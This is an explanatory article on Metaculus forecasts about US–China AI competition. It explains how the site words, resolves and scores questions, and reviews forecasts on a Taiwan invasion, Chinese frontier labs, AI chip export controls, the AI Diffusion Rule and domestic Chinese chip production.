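# Metaculus forecasts on US–China AI competition, chips and export controls

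## How Metaculus questions are forecast, resolved and scored

Metaculus is a website where volunteers put probabilities on precisely worded questions about the future. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded it. Since 2022 it has carried several sets of questions on AI competition between the United States and China, covering Chinese frontier models (models near the most advanced of their time), AI chip manufacturing, US export controls on those chips, Taiwan's security and US AI policy.

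Metaculus resembles a prediction market, but forecasters state probabilities directly instead of trading, and the site combines their answers into one figure. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, they do it for leaderboards, for cash prizes in some tournaments and for the pleasure of being right. To interpret the combined figure properly, readers need to know the question's exact wording and how the site calculates the figure. They need to take even more care with the score that later appears beside it.

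### From wording to resolution

Any user can propose a question, and volunteer moderators edit it before it opens. Most of the work goes into the resolution criteria, the written rules for settling the question. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could tell for certain whether its criteria had been met. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, but a question on whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP ranking before 2050 passes.

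The criteria for Metaculus' *Will a Chinese firm make a large order of domestic AI chips* are similarly precise. An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models, and a large order is one for more than 20,000 of them. The buyer must have its headquarters in China, and the chips must be both designed and manufactured domestically. The order must come before 1 January 2027, which on Metaculus means before 00:00 UTC on that day, and there must be a credible report of it. Metaculus generally accepts journalism, academic work and statements by bodies with direct knowledge, as long as there is no serious controversy about them. It generally rejects unsourced blog and social media posts. Longer definitions go into the fine print below the criteria. A background section gives context, but administrators use it to resolve questions only in rare cases and on some older questions.

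The requirement of a report matters here because a Chinese company could buy 20,000 chips and keep quiet about it, and the question would still resolve No. Forecasters are therefore estimating the chance of a *reported* order. An earlier Metaculus question, on whether any prediction market would cost its users at least $1 million before 2023, illustrates the reason for this rule. One news story could have proved Yes, but proving No would have taken endless research, and the administrators left the question unscored. If they had been willing to accept a Yes and cancel the question otherwise, forecasters would have learned to raise their probabilities on every question of that kind. Resolving No unless a credible source reports the event removes that incentive, but it misses events that stay secret.

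Forecasting on a question runs from its open date to its close date. Metaculus strongly discourages changes to the text once the question has opened. The resolution date is often only a guess at when the answer will be known. A question like "Will X happen before 2027?" can resolve Yes as soon as X happens, but it normally can't resolve No until the deadline has passed. Nearly all early resolutions of such questions are therefore Yes, which has large effects on the scores.

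Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when they cannot establish what happened, as with a question on whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv in 2022. They annul a question when the facts are clear but its text did not cover them or one of its assumptions turned out to be false. Neither kind counts towards anyone's score. Metaculus introduced annulment in April 2023; before then, it labelled both kinds Ambiguous.

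### The community prediction

The main number on a question page is the community prediction, a median of the forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. To compute it, Metaculus takes each person's latest forecast and numbers these from oldest to newest, starting at 1. Forecast number n gets a weight proportional to e^√n. The community prediction is the value with half of the total weight on either side.

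Under these weights, the newest forecast on a question with 37 forecasters counts about 160 times as much as the oldest and nearly six times as much as the middle one in order of recency. The six newest forecasts hold about 46% of the weight. As a rule of thumb, a substantial change in the community prediction takes new forecasts from about √N people, where N is the number of forecasters, or six people out of 37 and ten out of 100.

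The community prediction can also move when nobody changes their mind. In an example from Metaculus, Alex holds 80% on a question for five days, Bailey holds 60% for the first three days and then withdraws, and Cedar joins on the second day at 20%. The community prediction falls from 70% to 60% when Cedar joins, and to 50% when Bailey leaves. Withdrawals are now routine because, by default, the site removes a forecast after a tenth of the question's planned life unless the forecaster renews it. On a three-year question, that is between three and four months. An old question can therefore have many forecasters but few active forecasts.

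Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts do not draw later ones towards them. By default, it also excludes AI forecasting bots from the community prediction.

### Kinds of question

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster gives one probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. On a numeric or date question, the forecaster draws a probability curve over the possible answers, and the page shows the median and quartiles of the community's combined curve. In September 2025, the community's median for the number of frontier AI labs in the world at the end of that year was 5.56, with the middle half of the probability between 4.2 and 7.7. If the range has an open end, forecasters can also put probability on answers beyond it. Multiple-choice questions offer mutually exclusive options whose probabilities add up to 100%. A question group looks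 similar but consists of separate questions on one page, so its probabilities need not add up to 100%.

In a conditional pair, one of two forms of conditional question, forecasters predict how a second question (the child) will resolve if a first question (the parent) resolves Yes, and how it will resolve if the parent resolves No. Once the parent has resolved, Metaculus annuls the branch that did not occur, and the other branch takes the child's answer. The site's current rules require both questions to be yes-or-no, but a pair that Metaculus (2023) opened in May 2023 has a child whose answer is a date. The parent was whether China would have a frontier AI lab before 2026, and the child was when the first "weakly general" AI system would become publicly known. The parent resolved Yes, so only the Yes branch remains to be resolved.

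The second form is an ordinary question with an "if" in its wording. In Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained...* (2024), forecasters estimated the probability that a Chinese firm would have trained a frontier model on American cloud computers, if some Chinese firm had produced such a model by the end of 2024. This form has no second branch, so forecasters give only one probability, for the case where the condition holds. If the condition fails, there is nothing to resolve.

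A conditional forecast doesn't show whether forecasters think the condition causes the outcome, though it is easily read that way. For example, forecasters might expect general AI sooner if China has a frontier lab because they think competition speeds up progress, or only because more frontier labs would be a sign that AI is advancing quickly anyway.

### Scores

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the baseline score, which compares a forecast with a know-nothing guess. On a yes-or-no question that guess is 50%, and the formula comes to

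baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who says 83% and sees a Yes has p = 0.83 and scores about 73. A forecast of 50% scores 0 whatever happens. Someone who says 1% and sees a No gave 99% to the right answer, and scores about 99. Mistakes cost far more than successes earn: the same 83% followed by a No scores about −156, and 99% followed by a No scores −564.

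Because of this asymmetry, forecasters get their highest expected score by entering the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance has an expected score of +28 if they enter 80%. Entering 90% would score higher if the question resolved Yes, but it lowers the expected score to +21, and entering 99% lowers it to −34. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

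Scoring for numeric and date questions is similar, but uses the height of the forecaster's curve at the true answer instead of p. When both ends of the range are closed, the score is 50 times the natural logarithm of that height, where a flat curve has height 1. A curve with a height of 2 at the true answer therefore earns about 35.

The peer score compares a forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between the natural logarithm of the forecaster's p and the logarithms of everyone else's. If the answer in the example above is Yes, Alex's 80% and Cedar's 20% on the last two days give Alex a score of +139 and Cedar −139 while those forecasts stand. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero across the forecasters. The community prediction also has a peer score, which is usually positive because a median beats most of the individual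 forecasts in it. The baseline score is more useful for judging the community against events, although it overstates everyone's skill on an easy question.

### Why a good forecast can have a poor score

The forecast on Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) stood at 81% when the question resolved Yes. Under the baseline score formula, an 81% forecast scores about 70 on a question that resolves Yes, but Metaculus published a community baseline score of 2.0 for this one.

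The early resolution accounts for nearly all of the gap. The formula gives the score at a single moment, and Metaculus averages those scores over the question's whole planned run, from the opening to the *scheduled* close. If a question resolves early, every remaining day counts as 0. This one opened on 11 January 2024 and was due to close on 31 December 2026, but it resolved on 15 February 2024, after 35 of its planned 1,085 days. A score of 70 for 35 days and 0 for the other 1,050 gives an average of 2.2. The remaining difference of 0.2 would be expected if the forecast was a little lower earlier in those 35 days, since a steady 77% would give 2.0.

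The same arithmetic works for *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023). The forecast stood at 83%, and the question resolved Yes after 364 of 946 days. The predicted score is about 28, and Metaculus published 25.5. The question on American cloud computers differs because it ran its full term.

| Question | Last forecast | Answer | Score of that forecast at one moment | Days run, of days planned | Expected average | Published score |
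|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Chinese model before 2027 | 81% | Yes | 70 | 35 of 1,085 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Frontier lab in China before 2026 | 83% | Yes | 73 | 364 of 946 | 28 | 25.5 |
| Chinese frontier model trained on US cloud | 15% | No | 77 | full term | 77 | 40.4 |

The 40.4 in the last row probably reflects earlier forecasts, since early resolution cannot explain it. The score covers the forecast's whole history, not just the final value shown on the page. A steady 34% would have earned about 40, so the community forecast must have been well above 15% for much of 2024 and fallen later.

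When a question resolves early, Metaculus counts the remaining days as zeros. This can seem harsh on people who were right, but Metaculus defends it as a way to reward honest forecasts. In its example, an employee with a performance review this week sees a 20% chance of failing it and losing the job immediately, and otherwise a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. The honest forecast of job loss is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. If scores covered only the days before resolution, an honest forecaster could expect +36, while someone who forecast 99% in the first week and 5% afterwards could expect +68, because the question can resolve early only as Yes. With the zeros included, the expected scores are +56 for the honest forecaster and +48 for the other.

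The rule is sound as an incentive, but it makes the published scores a poor guide to how well the community did on any one question. Dividing each score by the share of the run that had passed corrects most of this distortion. The scores of 2.0 and 25.5 become 62 and 66, which makes the two forecasts about equally good, as their percentages suggest. The community's peer scores on the two questions, 0.5 and 5.1, become roughly 15 and 13.

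### How much a small crowd can bear

Many of the questions on China, chips and export controls drew between 15 and 60 forecasters. The one on a frontier Chinese model had 37, and the one on American cloud computers had 26. Metaculus describes its community prediction as well calibrated across the site as a whole, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Its record on AI questions is weaker.

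The most relevant test of Metaculus forecasts began in 2019, when the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress, with prize money. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. Prieto (2023) found in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that the forecasts only narrowly beat chance. On a scale where giving every outcome equal probability scores 0, they averaged 0.70 when the questions closed, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric and date questions on the site. Forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in compute, the processing power available for AI and other work.

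Prieto found no correlation between crowd size and accuracy for crowds of 25 to 100 forecasters, and suggested that adding people beyond 25 brings little further benefit. An earlier Metaculus series, answered by top forecasters and AI safety specialists, did much better, averaging 1.77. That average covers only 11 questions, so it is only weak evidence that the choice of forecasters matters more than their number.

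This evidence is limited because a sample of 69 questions could easily miss a modest effect. Prieto also scored a different aggregate, the "Metaculus prediction", which weighted people by their track records and which the site retired in November 2024. Still, having only 30 or 40 forecasters does not seem reason enough to discount a forecast. Prieto's data are no guide to questions with fewer than 25 forecasters. With 15 forecasters, the four newest forecasts hold more than half of the weight, so a ten-point jump may come from a few people on one afternoon.

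### Why chips matter

Nearly all of these question sets involve chips because compute is the part of AI development that a government can most easily cut off. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. For the most advanced ones, TSMC needs machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV lithography). Only the Dutch firm ASML sells these machines, and the Dutch government has not let it ship them to China. The best-known Chinese AI chips are Huawei's Ascend line, and China's main manufacturer of advanced chips is SMIC. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling China any chip that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of its links to other chips, as Nvidia's A100 and H100 did. The same export controls covered equipment for making advanced chips, including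 processors of the 16 or 14 nanometre generation and below (smaller is more advanced), and restricted the help that Americans could give to Chinese factories working at that level. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links and were therefore still legal to sell. In October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed test and set new limits on total performance and on performance for a given chip area, which the A800 and H800 also exceeded. It also tightened the rules on equipment and extended the licence requirement for chips to several dozen more countries, to make it harder for Chinese buyers to get them through other countries.

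## The first questions, 2022 and 2023: Taiwan, Chinese frontier labs and limits on compute

China claims Taiwan as its territory, and a war over the island could cut off the supply of most leading AI chips. Metaculus opened its question on an invasion on 6 May 2022, five months before the first US export controls on AI chips. In May 2023 it added questions on frontier labs and on how the US government might restrict compute and AI software.

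### Taiwan

The Metaculus user casens (2022) asked *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*, with a series of deadlines running to 2035 and a separate forecast for each. Each deadline is the first day of the year listed. Metaculus resolved the 2025 row No on 1 January 2025, so the figure for "2028" is the chance of an invasion before the end of 2027. An invasion counts only if China has deployed at least 1,000 military personnel to Taiwan in order to bring the main island under its rule. A blockade alone would not count.

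In both December 2024 and February 2025, Metaculus put the chance of an invasion at 25% before 2030 and 35% before 2035. Both figures were higher in the next saved copy, which probably dates from July. A dash in the table means the saved copy shows no figure.

| Invasion before | December 2024 | About July 2025 | Mid-November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1% | resolved No | resolved No |
| 2026 | – | 5% | 0.4% |
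| 2028 | – | 20% | 10% |
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | – |
| 2035 | 35% | 41% | – |

The forecast for 2025 fell from 5% to 0.4% mostly because only six weeks of the year remained by mid-November. The fall from 20% to 10% for the 2028 deadline is more interesting because the implied chance for 2026 and 2027 together also fell, from about 16% in July to just under 10% in November, assuming that 2025 ended peacefully. Either forecasters had become less worried about those two years, or the people who kept their forecasts current were a less worried group than before.

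The July figures suggest that forecasters expected the danger to be greatest in 2026 and 2027, at about 8% a year, falling to 6–7% a year in 2028 and 2029 and 3–4% a year from 2030 to 2034. The early peak may be because China's armed forces have 2027 as a target year for their reforms. In March 2026 ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence think tank, judged an attack unlikely while only Xi Jinping and one general remained to run the Central Military Commission. But it also raised the possibility that Xi had dismissed his top general, Zhang Youxia, for thinking an immediate attack infeasible and preferring a 2035 deadline.

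So far the low forecasts have been right. The 2025 row's baseline score of 90.6 is what a steady forecast of 6% would have earned. A separate one-year Metaculus question, *In 2023 will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan?*, drew 223 forecasters, finished at 0.1% and resolved No. Its score of 97.2 matches a steady 2%. These results can't show whether 6% was too high or too low, because an event with a true chance of 15% would usually not happen either. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reviewed forecasts made between 2013 and 2023 and found that forecasters also rated the overall risk of war as low, though many experts expected China to use some kind of force within ten years.

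Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a market called *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* that pays out according to the Metaculus answer. It stood at 33% on 2 November 2025 and 32% in May 2026. A bot commented that the market was far too high, but it was comparing the price with the roughly 12% that Metaculus forecasters gave for 2028, not the 30% they had given for 2030 in July. The two sites may still have differed by November. If Metaculus forecasters had kept their July view of the risk in 2028 and 2029, their 10% for the 2028 deadline would imply about 21% for 2030, some 12 points below Manifold. To agree with Manifold, they would have needed to put the risk for those two years at one in four, double their July estimate.

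Metaculus forecasters consider a Chinese blockade of Taiwan much more likely than an invasion. On *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023), 90 forecasters gave a blockade a 40% chance before 2030 and a 70% chance before 2035. On *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond* (2022), which had 1,260 forecasters, the community prediction in October 2024 was a 65% chance that the US would respond with military force.

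Far fewer people have forecast whether an invasion would succeed. In Metaculus' conditional pair *Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, ten forecasters gave China a 70% chance of controlling half of Taiwan by 2050 if it invades and an 11% chance if it doesn't. Without an invasion, China would have to gain control some other way, such as through a negotiated union or Taiwan's surrender to a blockade. If a blockade is 70% likely by 2035, the ten must expect most blockades to fail, unless they disagree with the 90 about how likely a blockade is. With so few forecasters, neither conditional estimate is strong evidence.

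### TSMC

Metaculus' *Will there be an emergency shutdown at a Taiwan Semiconductor (TSMC) facility* before 2025 was about disruption short of war. Its background text, which a Manifold question of the same name reproduces, suggests that China might use cyberattacks or social engineering against TSMC to slow AI developers who depend on Nvidia. The forecast was 4% in October 2024 and 1% in December, with 33 forecasters.

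On 3 April 2024 a strong earthquake interrupted production at TSMC. It evidently did not count, because the question was still open eight months later. Manifold resolved its copy of the question as No on 1 January 2025. Metaculus' own resolution does not appear in any saved copy, but No is by far the most likely. The earthquake might have counted under slightly different wording. In a similar question on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting site run by the think tank RAND, a natural disaster would count if it stopped a TSMC factory in Taiwan for at least 24 hours, but the deadline passed two days before the earthquake.

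Metaculus forecasters gave higher odds to TSMC losing large numbers of wafers, the silicon discs on which it makes chips, to attack or sabotage before mid-2027. In October 2024 they put the chance of losing 10,000 in one month at 27.8%, 30,000 in one month at 16%, and 300,000 in a year at 14%. These forecasts are hard to reconcile with Metaculus' conditional pair *Chinese Cyberattack on Taiwan Grid by 2030?*, in which forecasters gave wafer losses a 10% chance if the cyberattack happens and 1% if it doesn't. The overall probability has to lie between those two, and even 14% is above both. The pair may use a different threshold, or forecasts may have changed between the two dates. The pair also had only 12 forecasters.

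### Frontier labs in China and other non-democracies

*Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) opened on 2 May 2023 with two years and eight months to run. It resolved Yes after four months, on 6 September 2023, with 43 forecasters and the forecast at 85%. A narrower question about a frontier lab in China opened on 30 May 2023 and resolved Yes almost a year later, on 28 May 2024, with the Metaculus forecast at 83%.

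Saved copies of the two pages include neither the definition of "frontier" nor the name of the model that settled each question. The closest available definition comes from a related question on whether frontier labs would agree to limit their AI's capabilities. According to Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind qualified in April 2023, and Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would qualify with roughly ten times more training compute. The definition therefore depended at least partly on compute. A lab may have qualified if its largest training run was within a factor of ten of the largest anywhere, which is how a Metaculus workshop defined a leading developer that spring.

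The first question probably resolved because of Falcon 180B, a language model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Arab News' *Abu Dhabi research center launches Falcon 180B model* (2023) covered its launch in the same week as the resolution. A Chinese model is an unlikely trigger, since it should also have resolved the China question, which stayed open for almost nine more months.

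Falcon makes it possible to check how demanding a factor-of-ten test would have been. According to GCC AI Research's *Technology Innovation Institute Introduces World's Most Powerful Open LLM*, the institute trained the model's 180 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 3.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A standard approximation for training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

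which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Outside estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, released six months earlier, are around 2 × 10²⁵. Falcon would therefore have passed with about a fifth of GPT-4's compute. It led a public ranking of open models and came near GPT-4 in performance, according to the same summary, but it did not match it.

That is a fairly low bar. A forecaster who took "frontier" to mean level with OpenAI would have been forecasting something different and harder to achieve. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that in the coming years about 14 to 16 models will be within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. For both questions, a lab had to qualify only once, and because the bar rises with the leaders, it can later drop out. This may be why *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz,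 PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023) had a community estimate of only six labs in November 2025, two more than in April 2023.

It is unclear what caused the China question to resolve in May 2024. The separate question on a frontier Chinese *model* had already resolved Yes in February, so the two presumably used different criteria. In September 2025, 24 forecasters estimated that the gap in training compute between the largest models from non-authoritarian and authoritarian countries would be 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations at the start of 2030, not much more than the estimate for GPT-4's entire training. The middle half of their probability ran from 4.8 × 10²⁴ to 3.4 × 10²⁶, so they considered a much larger lead possible.

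### Limits on compute and reporting by chip buyers

A government worried about AI could limit how much computing hardware anyone may own, much as it regulates weapons or dangerous chemicals. Metaculus' *Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?* opened in May 2022. The forecast was 41.9% in February 2025, with the middle half of forecasts between 22.1% and 60%, and 39.9% by June 2026. A constant chance of about 2% a year that restrictions are imposed would give roughly the latter figure.

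The 2023 version, Metaculus' *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*, had a much nearer deadline. It covered limits on the capacity individuals or companies may have before 2026, and it resolved No. Its forecast was 0.6% in September 2025, according to the list of related questions beside will_aldred's *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute* (2024), which also resolved No. Manifold's question with the same title as the Metaculus one was still at 1.5% on 17 December. These forecasts were made too close to the deadline to show what forecasters thought in 2023.

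A milder policy would be to make big buyers of AI chips report what they do with them. Metaculus' *Will the US require purchasers of large numbers of GPUs to report* had a deadline at the end of 2025 and stood at 21.1% in December 2024, with 34 forecasters. GPUs are graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. The background text in Manifold's copy of the question describes two ways to track them, through software built into the chip or at the data centre. Manifold's copy fell from 18% in July 2025 to 3% on 17 December. The Metaculus question very likely resolved No, though no saved copy shows the resolution.

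The government had come close to such a rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report very large computing clusters and any training run above 10²⁶ operations. It did not require buyers to report how they used their chips, and the Metaculus question was still open 14 months later. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Because of the change of government, Metaculus that day annulled *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), a question about models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Forecasters had given a 90% chance of a Yes before 2026, apparently based on how fast they thought training runs would grow.

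### The workshop with the Future of Life Institute

In the spring of 2023 Metaculus also put questions to a smaller, more expert group, at a two-day workshop held with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just called for a six-month pause in leading AI development. About 20 professional forecasters and subject specialists took part, and on average five or six answered each question. Metaculus warned that the medians had only "low to moderate resilience".

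The group gave limits on compute capacity a 15% chance by 2027. It put the chance of such limits by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first and 10% otherwise. The definition was broad, covering any disaster that led a head of state, or a senior minister or adviser, from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. Participants thought such a catastrophe was 80% likely by 2030. No limits on compute capacity had been imposed by June 2026, when the 2050 question was still open.

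Participants also gave a 15% chance that the US government would require reports on large training runs by 2026. On a plain reading, Biden's order did that within about six months. Participants gave a 45% chance that there would be an open-source equal of GPT-4 by 2027, and developers released several well before then. These outcomes don't refute forecasts of 15% and 45%, but both forecasts erred toward expecting too little, as in the tournament that Prieto analysed.

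The workshop produced scenarios as well as probabilities. In one scenario, about how the world might pause AI development, increasingly strict export controls kept China at least five years behind the best language models. The participants offered this as an illustration, without a probability. By July 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) placed DeepSeek, Qwen and three other Chinese model families at or near the frontier. The group was pessimistic about diplomacy and gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 giving each a view of the other's large training runs.

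### AI software and the Diffusion Rule

Of the May 2023 questions on US policy, the one with the highest odds was whether the government would extend export controls from chips to AI software. At the time, American companies could sell generative AI services worldwide under general export rules, according to the background text in Manifold's *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software*. By December 2024, the 73 forecasters on Metaculus' question of the same name gave a 75% chance of such controls before 2026.

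A month later, in January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department published something very similar, the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips, with easy terms for close allies, limits for most other countries and a near-total bar for China. It also controlled model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer. Under a new entry in the control list, 4E091, companies would need a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Models with openly published weights were exempt. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2026) explains that the rule's legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act, which gives the department power over technologies with both civilian and military uses, including commercial AI.

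The rule took effect in January, but companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls*, the department had still not formally repealed the rule in late October 2025.

If publishing a binding rule counts as enacting export controls, the answer to the Metaculus question was Yes from January 2025. But the question was still open in September, at 65% with 80 forecasters, so the administrators had either rejected that reading or not yet ruled on it. There was reason to doubt that the rule counted, because no company ever had to obtain a licence under the weights control, and export law classes 4E091 as technology rather than software. The rule also let companies sell foreigners access to a model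 while keeping the weights at home.

No saved copy shows how Metaculus resolved the question, but indirect evidence suggests it resolved No. Manifold's copy fell from 80% in July 2025 to 4% on 17 December, so its traders had stopped expecting the January rule to count. No later measure led to a Yes either, since the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*, which covered controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights in 2025, resolved No with a final forecast of 5%.

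The policy returned in another form less than six months after the deadline. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because there might be a way around their safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The department later reversed the ban on Fable 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model, which implies that the Diffusion Rule was only ever a plan. The order also resembled the restriction Metaculus asked about in *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023), which concerned the interfaces that let customers' software use a model. In October 2025, 93 forecasters gave such a restriction a 1.9% chance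 of happening before 2026.

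## The Chinese AI Chips Tournament, from December 2023

On 6 December 2023, Metaculus opened a tournament on how far China could get in making its own AI chips. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), wrote the questions. *Metaculus Launches Chinese AI Chips Tournament* (christian and Aldred, 2023) describes IAPS as a think tank that works to reduce the risks of frontier AI. IAPS wanted to know how Chinese AI systems would compare with those of labs like OpenAI, and whether the Chinese state would approve large-scale chip smuggling. According to Metaculus' *Chinese AI Chips* (2023), the tournament has 27 questions and no prize money. A second round, on broader aspects of Chinese AI, opened on 11 January 2024, and the longest questions run until the start of 2033.

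### The resolved questions

The question of whether there would be a frontier Chinese model before 2027 resolved Yes after 35 days, when the forecast was 81% and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 65% to 90%. The early resolution was more surprising than the Yes, because if the chance of such a model was spread evenly over the three years, 81% overall implies only about 5% for the first 35 days. Either forecasters had missed a model that was about to qualify, or they interpreted "frontier" more strictly than the administrators did.

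Forecasters were less sure about a Metaculus question (2024) on whether a Chinese company would place a large order for AI chips from the United States or an allied country before 2027. Their forecast was 31% in October 2024 and 50%, from 29 forecasters, when the question resolved Yes. The baseline score of −11.3 is about what a steady 40% forecast would have earned if the question resolved Yes after a year. No saved copy shows which report settled the question, but Nvidia's accounts suggest that 31% was too low. The company sold about $17 billion of products to China in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. If "large" meant more than 20,000 chips, as in the question on domestic chips, an order of about that size at $15,000 a chip would have cost about $300 million, or less than 2% of those sales. Orders that large almost certainly existed, so the main uncertainty was whether a credible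 source would report one.

Nvidia's accounts also settled a question that the Metaculus user DerMannOhneEigenschaften (2023) asked about China's share of the company's revenue. The question covered each quarter of that fiscal year and drew 16 forecasters. For one quarter, Metaculus showed a median of 13.9%, with the middle half of the probability between 9.8% and 18.4%. The answer was 9.56%. That matches Nvidia's filing for the quarter to April 2024, in which China and Hong Kong accounted for $2.49 billion of $26.04 billion. The share later rose, and for the full year it was about 13%, closer to the median. Nvidia assigns sales by billing address, so its filings don't show where the chips ended up.

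The fourth question was whether the US government would restrict Chinese developers' access to American cloud computing before 2025. The 48 forecasters gave this a 1% chance when the question closed, and it resolved No on 17 January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule came out the same week, after the question's deadline.

### What the No on cloud training means

Chinese firms could still legally rent American computers, so they could have trained a frontier model on them. Metaculus forecasters gave this a 24% chance in an early copy of the question and 15% at the end of 2024. The question also required that a Chinese frontier model exist. That condition had been met in February, so the question resolved No because the training condition was not met.

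The No resolution is weak evidence that no such training took place, because unreported training would also have led to a No. Cloud companies keep their customers' business private, and a Chinese lab gains little by announcing that it depends on American hardware.

The No is stronger evidence that no such training happened if such training would usually become public. If half of cases would become public, a 15% forecast of a *reported* case implies a 30% chance that one happened, and a year without a report lowers that only to about 18%. If 90% would become public, the same forecast implies a chance of about 17%, which falls to 2% after a year without a report. The true disclosure rate seems closer to 50%, although nobody has measured it.

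### An order for 20,000 Chinese chips

The question about a large order of domestic AI chips also depends on a report, though many forecasters seem to have regarded it as settled. The forecast rose from 95% in October 2024, with 38 forecasters, to 99.9%, the highest the site allows, in September 2025, with 49. But in June 2026 Metaculus still listed the question as open, at 90% with 70 forecasters.

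The obstacle may be the requirement that the chips be both designed and fabricated in China. Press reports in autumn 2024 put ByteDance's orders of Huawei's Ascend 910B that year at more than 100,000, which is easily enough. But TSMC in Taiwan had made many of the processors inside those chips, and Huawei had obtained them through an intermediary. An administrator who applied the requirement strictly could therefore accept that ByteDance placed the order but not count it.

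Later evidence is stronger. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that the delivery company Meituan trained a model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic accelerators. Someone almost certainly bought those chips, but the article doesn't name the buyer or the factory that made them, so it still doesn't show that the criteria were met.

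The fall from 99.9% to 90% probably reflects that gap. Forecasters who thought the event had already occurred would have expected a quick Yes, and each month without one made a strict reading more likely. Scoring near the top of the scale is also lopsided, since moving from 90% to 99.9% adds 15 points to the baseline score if the answer is Yes and subtracts about 660 if it is No.

### A frontier model trained on Chinese chips

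In Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024), forecasters estimate the chance that, if a Chinese firm trains a frontier AI model before 2027, at least one such model will have been trained mainly on Chinese chips. They were divided at first, then became fairly confident, and later grew less confident.

| Date of copy | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 54% | about 22 |
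| Undated, before September 2025 | 71% | 27 |
| September 2025 | about 85% | – |
| November 2025 | 80% | 43 |
| June 2026 | 69% | – |

The September figure comes from Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 85.00% on 2025-09-12* (2025), a question about what the forecast would be a week later. The November figure appeared beside a question by HamishL (2025) on Chinese chip sales to Russia.

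The answer appeared to become Yes in February 2026, when the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, released its language model GLM-5. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026), an article on a site for sharing AI models, says Reuters reported that Zhipu had trained the model entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, and adds that Zhipu had not confirmed this. But the Reuters story on the release does not include the claim about training. It cites a company statement that Zhipu used domestic chips, including Ascend, "for inference", which means running a finished model to answer users.

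Inference is much easier for Chinese chips than training. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, divides a model's life into pre-training on huge amounts of data, lighter post-training to make it follow instructions, and inference. In mid-June 2026, Chinese labs widely used domestic chips for inference, but no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on them. Earlier that month, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Ascend chips had been used to post-train a DeepSeek model. Post-training alone would not satisfy the "primarily" requirement, because pre-training takes most of the compute. The forecast's fall to 69%, with a little over six months left, fits this evidence.

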